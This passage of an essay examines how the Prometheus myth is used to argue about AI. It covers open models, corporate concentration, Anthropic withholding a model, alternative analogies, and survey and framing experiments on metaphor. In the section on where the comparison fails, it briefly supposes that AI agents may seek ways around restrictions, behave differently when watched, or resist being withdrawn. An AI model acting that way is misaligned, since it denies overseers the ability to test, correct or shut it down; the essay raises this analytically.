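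The punishment in the myth corresponds here to the harm from open models. Altman expects these models to cause a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or change the models and nobody can recall them. Altman would not ban them. He said society will have to accept "some fairly severe cyber incidents" in exchange for the liberty they bring.

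Altman therefore combines the hero of *Prometheus Bound* with Hesiod's version of the myth, in which humans are punished for the theft. In the tragedy the giver suffers and the humans keep the fire. In Altman's version the people who suffer most would be those harmed by misuse, such as a hospital whose records somebody has encrypted or a family whose savings have vanished, and they may never have used the model or agreed to the bargain. The bargain may still be a good one. Societies accept road deaths in return for cars, and a ban on open models would do harm too, partly by giving more power to whoever controls the closed ones. But accepting a risk on other people's behalf is a political decision. Altman objects to a priesthood that would make such decisions for the public, so he should explain who ought to make this one.

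The comparison with fire also fits open models better than it fits most of what OpenAI sells. People can copy an open model without asking its developer, just as they can light one torch from another. ChatGPT, however, runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can change it, charge more for it or cut off a user.

### Fire by subscription

Antonio L. Martínez bases an objection on this in *Lo que Prometeo no se imaginó* (2026), a column for the newspaper *Perfil*. He teaches computing in Argentina and works on software security for the Buenos Aires city government. He starts from a moment he thinks readers overlook. After the theft, Zeus goes after Prometheus but doesn't try to take back the fire, because humans already have it. Martínez says Zeus can still control who gave it, on what terms and at what price.

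Martínez then casts OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft as Olympus, because only they have the data, computing power and researchers to build a leading model. Everybody else gets the fire through a connection to the companies' systems, pays by the token (a small piece of text) and accepts terms that can change from one quarter to the next. His example is the city government's contract for an AI system to replace telephone operators at its public help centre. The city got a layer on top of foreign models, so it paid "for the torch, not for the flame". In this version, Olympus hands over the fire for its own reasons rather than having it stolen, and the people who take it are left with a debt.

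His list of gods is out of date. It omits Anthropic, which had one of the strongest public models in 2026, and the Chinese developers whose open models a city could run on its own machines. Paying by the unit isn't sinister in itself, since electricity, Altman's other comparison, is metered and has empowered a great many people. But governments usually regulate electricity companies closely, because customers can't easily go elsewhere. Martínez thinks AI companies deliberately spread their products quickly, so that by the time regulators act, so many people depend on the companies that nobody wants to face the consequences of breaking them up. If that is right, the wide access that Altman offers as the protection against concentrated power can also help concentrate it.

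The playwright Bertolt Brecht had gone further in a 1945 sketch, in which the fire goes to the gods from the start and they use it to plunder human beings. This can happen without any greed or dishonesty on Prometheus's part if he is wrong about who will end up with the fire, a mistake that a sincere Altman could also make.

At the end of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. This is compatible with the October interview, since one can want everybody to have AI and still want to limit how powerful it becomes. But someone would have to enforce the limits, and in the Prometheus myth only Zeus has that kind of power.

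### Making more than one can foresee

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) opens with a caption saying that Prometheus stole fire from the gods, gave it to man and was tortured on a rock for eternity. It omits his rescue by Heracles. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and in 1954 the government he had built them for took away his security clearance. His punishment makes him a plausible Prometheus, but it is harder to find a theft in his story. The American government ordered the bombs, paid for them and kept them, which is closer to Brecht's plot than to Aeschylus's. The caption also describes fire as a gift to man and leaves out the people the bombs killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

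Oppenheimer's story is useful to people who want to restrain AI because he had little say over the bomb after helping to build it. Andreessen draws a different lesson, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin" and applying it to AI developers who warn about what they are building. He advises judging them by their actions rather than their words. This is a fair test of sincerity, and some of them would do badly on it. But vanity doesn't make a person's warning wrong, whether it is about the bomb or AI, and Andreessen, as a venture capitalist, has interests of his own.

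A second group of critics, whose original target was medicine, objects to the ambition itself. *Prometheus and the Drive to Mastery*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who saw in genetic engineering "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature, including human nature". He objected to "the drive to mastery", which he thought would destroy people's appreciation of their abilities as gifts. Clive Hamilton similarly accused some advocates of climate engineering of wanting "total domination of the planet". The post replies that most supporters of these technologies have narrower aims, such as changing certain human traits or preventing harmful changes to the climate, and do not think of themselves as seeking total control. It also considers whether they might have urges that they don't acknowledge.

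The Oxford reply is fair to most engineers, but it doesn't cover everyone. Williams and Srnicek called for "maximal mastery", and Andreessen writes that we will always be "the masters of technology". Triple Ampersand (2025) finds the same spirit among Silicon Valley's biohackers and "effective accelerationists", who treat the limits of human bodies and minds as obstacles to overcome.

Sandel's argument still transfers awkwardly to AI. He feared too much control, whereas people who worry about advanced AI mostly fear too little. Alignment is itself an attempt at mastery, so someone who took Sandel's complaint literally might hesitate over it. The myth doesn't support him very well either, since Epimetheus was the brother who appreciated his gift, and that gift, Pandora, released evils into the world.

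Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb in the 1950s, makes a better argument for restraint, one that holds even if nobody wants to dominate anything. He described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. He thought a person can kill thousands but can picture perhaps ten of the dead and mourn for one. Ordinary people doing their jobs can therefore use Prometheus's fire without the forethought he was named for, and bring about something that none of them has really foreseen.

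Accelerationists can answer Anders with Williams and Srnicek's argument that nobody can foresee everything, so people should act, watch what happens and correct their mistakes. People have learned to live with most technologies in roughly this way, but it works only if they can survive and undo the early mistakes. A company can withdraw a faulty service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw an open model, and nobody could count on withdrawing a system that was able to resist. Much of the disagreement over pace is about how many of AI's mistakes people will be able to correct.

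### One laboratory in two roles

The writer Whitney Milam has spent years helping two fusion-energy companies win public trust. In *Stealing Fire is the Easy Part*, she finds both of the Shelleys' stories in a single episode from 2026. By her account, access to Fable and Mythos stopped three days after their launch, following a government directive under export-control rules.

Milam says Anthropic was both Victor Frankenstein and Prometheus. It was Frankenstein when it withheld Mythos, deciding alone and behind closed doors what its creation could safely do. When the government stepped in, the company became Prometheus on the rock, protesting that the punishment was out of proportion. In her view, the state "played Zeus clumsily" because it did not trust the company to restrain itself and no accepted institution existed to restrain it. The public is asking "Why do you get to decide?" more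 than whether a certain model is safe.

She could have added a third role, that of Zeus, who withholds fire in Hesiod. A company that keeps its strongest model from the public does the same. Altman would presumably call it a priesthood. But advocates of restraint ask laboratories to hold back dangerous models, so Anthropic is blamed for secrecy because it was cautious. Milam would answer that caution isn't enough when the cautious company evaluates its own work.

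Her evidence is fusion, which she calls the most Promethean project people have ever attempted, yet which frightens them far less than AI does. She attributes this to outside oversight, set up before there was a product to regulate. A fusion company cannot decide by itself that a reactor is safe. Milam concedes that fusion had it easier, with decades for debate and a regulator already in place. This concession matters more than she suggests, because fusion companies have yet to put a power plant into commercial use. The public has therefore had little to be angry about, and it is hard to tell how much of the calm comes from good procedure.

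Milam also claims that accountability separates a celebrated Prometheus from a ruined one. But the Prometheus of the tragedy is both, and he answers to nobody. He keeps his secret and insults Zeus's messenger. Her point about institutions is sound without him. She names the American regulators of nuclear reactors and of medicines as models, but leaves the design of an AI regulator to a later argument. That design will have to deal with the fact that an inspector can visit a reactor, but once a developer has published an AI model, there may be thousands of copies on machines that no inspector knows about.

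## Where the comparison fails and whether it changes minds

Unlike fire, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can pursue a goal, and may do so in ways its users never intended. Precautions against fire work partly because fire cannot adapt to them. It doesn't look for a way around a firebreak or burn differently when an inspector is watching. People who test AI agents can't assume that an agent won't look for ways around restrictions or behave differently when it is being watched.

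A defender of the comparison could reply that fire has killed many people, and that AI can also do harm without aims of its own, for example when a criminal uses a model to write scams. That is right about misuse. The defender could add that the tradition has Pandora and Lucian's mud creatures for cases where an AI does have aims. But this changes AI's role in the myth partway through the argument. Someone who compares AI to fire to reassure people can't still offer that reassurance after comparing it to Pandora instead.

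### One theft, one hero

The theft of fire is over in a moment and nobody can undo it, but AI takes years to build. Developers have to obtain chips, data centres and training data, then train a model, test it and decide who may use it. They can delay any of these steps, and governments can regulate each one. Someone who thinks of AI as fire already stolen is likely to overlook most of these chances to intervene.

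The comparison is stronger for open models, since nobody can recall one after its release. But release comes near the end of a long process, and people kept making decisions about fire long after they had it. They built chimneys, organised fire brigades and banned thatched roofs in crowded cities.

The myth also has a single hero, whereas AI involves competing firms, governments, workers and users. A defender of the comparison can say that every story simplifies, and that the Greek versions have more characters than most people remember, including the reluctant Hephaestus, with whom some engineers may sympathise. A single hero also fits some cases, since the head of an AI company sometimes makes a decision that affects millions of people. The passivity of the humans in the myth is harder to defend. Nobody in any version asks them whether they want the fire, while people today can refuse to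 use AI, sue its makers or vote for someone who will regulate it.

Fire also reaches humans ready-made, so nobody in the story corresponds to the people whose work goes into AI. A comparison with ancient slavery does include such people. *Slaves and Other "Artificial Intelligences"* (Arthur-Montagne, 2026) describes rich Romans who used enslaved people as aids to thinking. The senator Herodes Atticus had a son who could not learn the alphabet, so he raised 24 slave boys alongside him and named each one after a letter. Calvisius Sabinus collected slaves who had memorised the Greek poets and had them supply him with verses to repeat at dinner parties. He insisted that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew.

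Arthur-Montagne argues that artificial intelligence has always depended on hidden labour. In modern AI, that includes the work of people who wrote the training text and people who label and check data. Sabinus is also a useful warning to users, because he owned people who knew things but didn't gain their knowledge himself, whereas people learn the arts from the Prometheus of the tragedy.

The slavery comparison also depends on who the slave stands for. It is about pay and credit if the slave stands for the worker behind the AI, but about whether people are wronging a machine if the slave stands for the AI itself. The second reading again leaves out the workers. Roman slaves were certainly people, which nobody can say with confidence of any AI system, and most workers behind AI are not slaves.

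### Whether to give the myth up

In *Why the Myth of Prometheus Haunts Talk of Technology?* (2024), Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech thinks writers should mostly abandon the myth. He noticed that experts who study technology and society rarely use it. He attributes this to their opposition to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society regardless of what people choose. These scholars look for the choices that people who invoke Prometheus tend to skip. Vinsel's example is an essay by the Icelandic author Andri Snær Magnason, which moves from inventors such as James Watt to enormous greenhouse gas emissions. He objects that billions of human decisions lie between the steam engine and the emissions.

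Vinsel concedes that technology feels beyond any individual's control. You can cycle to work and still suffer from climate change, or keep an old flip phone while everyone around you stares at a smartphone. But wars, pandemics and economic shifts are beyond individual control too, and he thinks the myth leads people to blame technology in particular. For example, many people assumed that automation had destroyed American manufacturing jobs, although the economist Susan Houseman and others found that efficiency gains in manufacturing had been very slow. Mistaking the cause in this way is likely to lead people to propose the wrong remedy.

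Vinsel could have taken his concession further, because governments, alone or together, can control some things that no individual can. States can end a war by signing a peace treaty, for example, though no private citizen can. The same may be true of AI, which is easy to forget when reading the Prometheus myth because it is about one thief and one tyrant.

His case against the myth itself is weaker than his case against vague uses of it. He says that people almost always mention Prometheus to stress the harm technology does, but Altman and the left-wing accelerationists took the comparison as a compliment. The Greek versions also include many choices, such as Zeus's decision to withhold fire and Epimetheus's decision to accept Pandora. A writer who used Plato's version, in which people who have fire still need justice, would be arguing nearly the opposite of determinism.

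The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg would probably have doubted that people can simply drop Prometheus. *Working on Modernity. Hans Blumenberg Reads Prometheus* (Weidner 2024) explains his view that myths help people cope with situations they cannot fully control, and that each retelling reworks a myth in response to new needs and pressures. In a Goethe poem from the 1770s, Prometheus tells Zeus to leave alone the hut that Zeus did not build. Weidner takes this Zeus to stand for the Christian God, from whom Goethe's generation was turning away. In the next century, the novelist Friedrich Spielhagen wanted Goethe's poem written on every locomotive. Brecht, in whose version the gods receive the fire, was writing just after the first atomic bombs.

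Blumenberg also held that people can get rid of an established mythical image only by replacing it with another myth. On that view, Vinsel's hope that "strong understanding" will take the place of myth is too optimistic, and a critic of the Prometheus comparison would do better to offer another story, as Arthur-Montagne does. Blumenberg may well be right that myths are hard to get rid of, but a myth can last for centuries without being a good guide to policy. A retelling that meets the needs of its time may also meet some people's needs much better than others'.

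Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that origin stories justify a social order by explaining who holds authority and making existing arrangements look natural and inevitable. She draws on the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's work in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people justified their claims to land with stories of ancestors who had come out of the ground there. She thinks technology founders who cast themselves as visionary disruptors are similarly claiming authority as well as advertising themselves.

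Her ancient examples are Pandora and Talos, a bronze giant, so applying her argument to Prometheus is an inference, though it fits fairly well. An executive who accepts the role of Prometheus also gets an excuse for acting without permission, since Prometheus defies a tyrant in the tragedy. But critics can use the same story against the executive by casting the company as Zeus, so the myth doesn't reliably give authority to whoever tells it.

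Schmer-Galunder also says that people who expect AI to cause human extinction and people who want to accelerate its development both treat AI's arrival as inevitable. Some of them do, but anyone who campaigns for a halt must believe a halt is possible.

### What people compare AI to

Both Vinsel and Schmer-Galunder assume that these stories influence how people think, so it would help to know whether ordinary people think of Prometheus at all. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans online to complete the phrase "AI is like", surveying about a thousand in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing unusable answers, including some that ChatGPT had probably written, they had about 11,800 metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 main types.

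The most common types were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). About 4% of answers compared AI to a genie or another mystical being, and 1% to a god. None of the 20 types is about Prometheus, and he does not appear in the answers that Cheng and colleagues print, though he might appear in the thousands they left out.

Fire appears in one printed answer, which compares AI to giving a caveman an object that makes fires and wheels "without giving him the opportunity to learn for themselves". The respondent describes a gift like Prometheus's without mentioning him, and makes much the same complaint as Seneca does in the story of Sabinus. Another person called AI a runaway train that "we can't stop", which expresses the determinism Vinsel objects to without using a myth. A third chose the golem, an artificial being from Jewish tradition,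 and expected it to turn on its creator, as in *Frankenstein*. Fifty-seven people called AI a thief, meaning that it steals writing, art and jobs from human beings, whereas Prometheus stole fire for them.

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score the answers, for instance by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". The share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34% over the period. The warmth they implied rose by 41%, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer, so Americans were, if anything, moving away from comparing AI to fire and towards comparing it to a companion.

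People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. The type of metaphor explained only 3% of the variation in trust, beyond the 12% explained by age, gender, race, date and use of AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show that the metaphors caused the differences in trust. Someone who already distrusts AI is likely to choose an unflattering comparison. The researchers describe the sample as nationally representative, but fewer than 3% of participants in any month were 65 or over, so it provides little evidence about older Americans.

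Most Americans also do not seem to regard AI as a forbidden power. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

### Whether a metaphor changes opinions

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. When the students proposed solutions, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group.

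In a second experiment the reports differed by only one word, and the figures were 71% and 54%. Hardly anyone in either experiment named the metaphor as an influence. In later experiments, participants chose an issue to investigate further, and the metaphor affected their choice when it opened the report but not when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read next. They also reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party did.

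Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. In a later version of the study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people chose policies from a list. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed it up in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a version of the text that called crime simply a "problem". The largest experiment included 1,026 people. On a scale from 0 (only reform measures) to 2 (only enforcement), the beast group averaged 1.05, the virus group 1.09 and the "problem" group 1.10. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the metaphor.

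Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had rated one of the listed policies, neighbourhood watch, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. After recoding it and combining part of the Dutch team's data with a new experiment, they found that 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus group. Recoding the answers after a failed replication is a little convenient, although the ratings did come from a separate group of people.

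A further test is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. When 521 people chose between police patrols and education, 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, against 53.4% of the virus group. The gap was less than half the original one. A single metaphor can probably move opinion on crime by a few percentage points in some conditions, but it would be unwise to expect a larger effect.

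The Prometheus comparison may well have less effect than that. Before the 2011 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people what a city should do about a real beast or a real virus. They agreed that the city should hunt the beast, and that it should trace the virus and stop it spreading. People who know the Prometheus myth don't agree like this on its lesson. Andreessen and Postrel drew opposite lessons from it, so a writer who mentions Prometheus without saying which version they mean can't predict which way readers' opinions will move, if they move at all.

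A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested the effect of comparing AI to Prometheus. The closest test is older and used Pandora. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a national survey experiment in which people who saw a "social progress" frame supported AI more than people who saw a "Pandora's box" frame. Pictures, including ones of menacing film AIs, made no difference. The gap between the frames is hard to attribute to the Pandora reference, because one frame was hopeful and the other ominous, and a plain warning might have had the same effect.

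Some evidence suggests that stories more generally matter to policymakers. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that narratives about AI persuaded American state legislators as much as expert information did. But those narratives were about AI's social, ethical and economic effects and were very different from the Prometheus myth. The FrameWorks Institute, in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends moving away from narratives centred on corporate interests and inevitable harms.

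The most recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested wording rather than myth. Between January and May 2026, Americans read seven or eight pages about AI, written in either humanlike or plain terms. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered 815 responses, including 97 from people who instead read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. The humanlike wording made no substantial difference to views on matters such as losing control of AI or who is responsible for harm, but the warnings did change people's views.

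So a direct argument about danger changed readers' views in a single session, while a change of wording didn't. That is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade readers by mentioning Prometheus instead of making an argument. But Hou and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and they acknowledge that humanlike language might have more effect on people who encounter it repeatedly over a long period.
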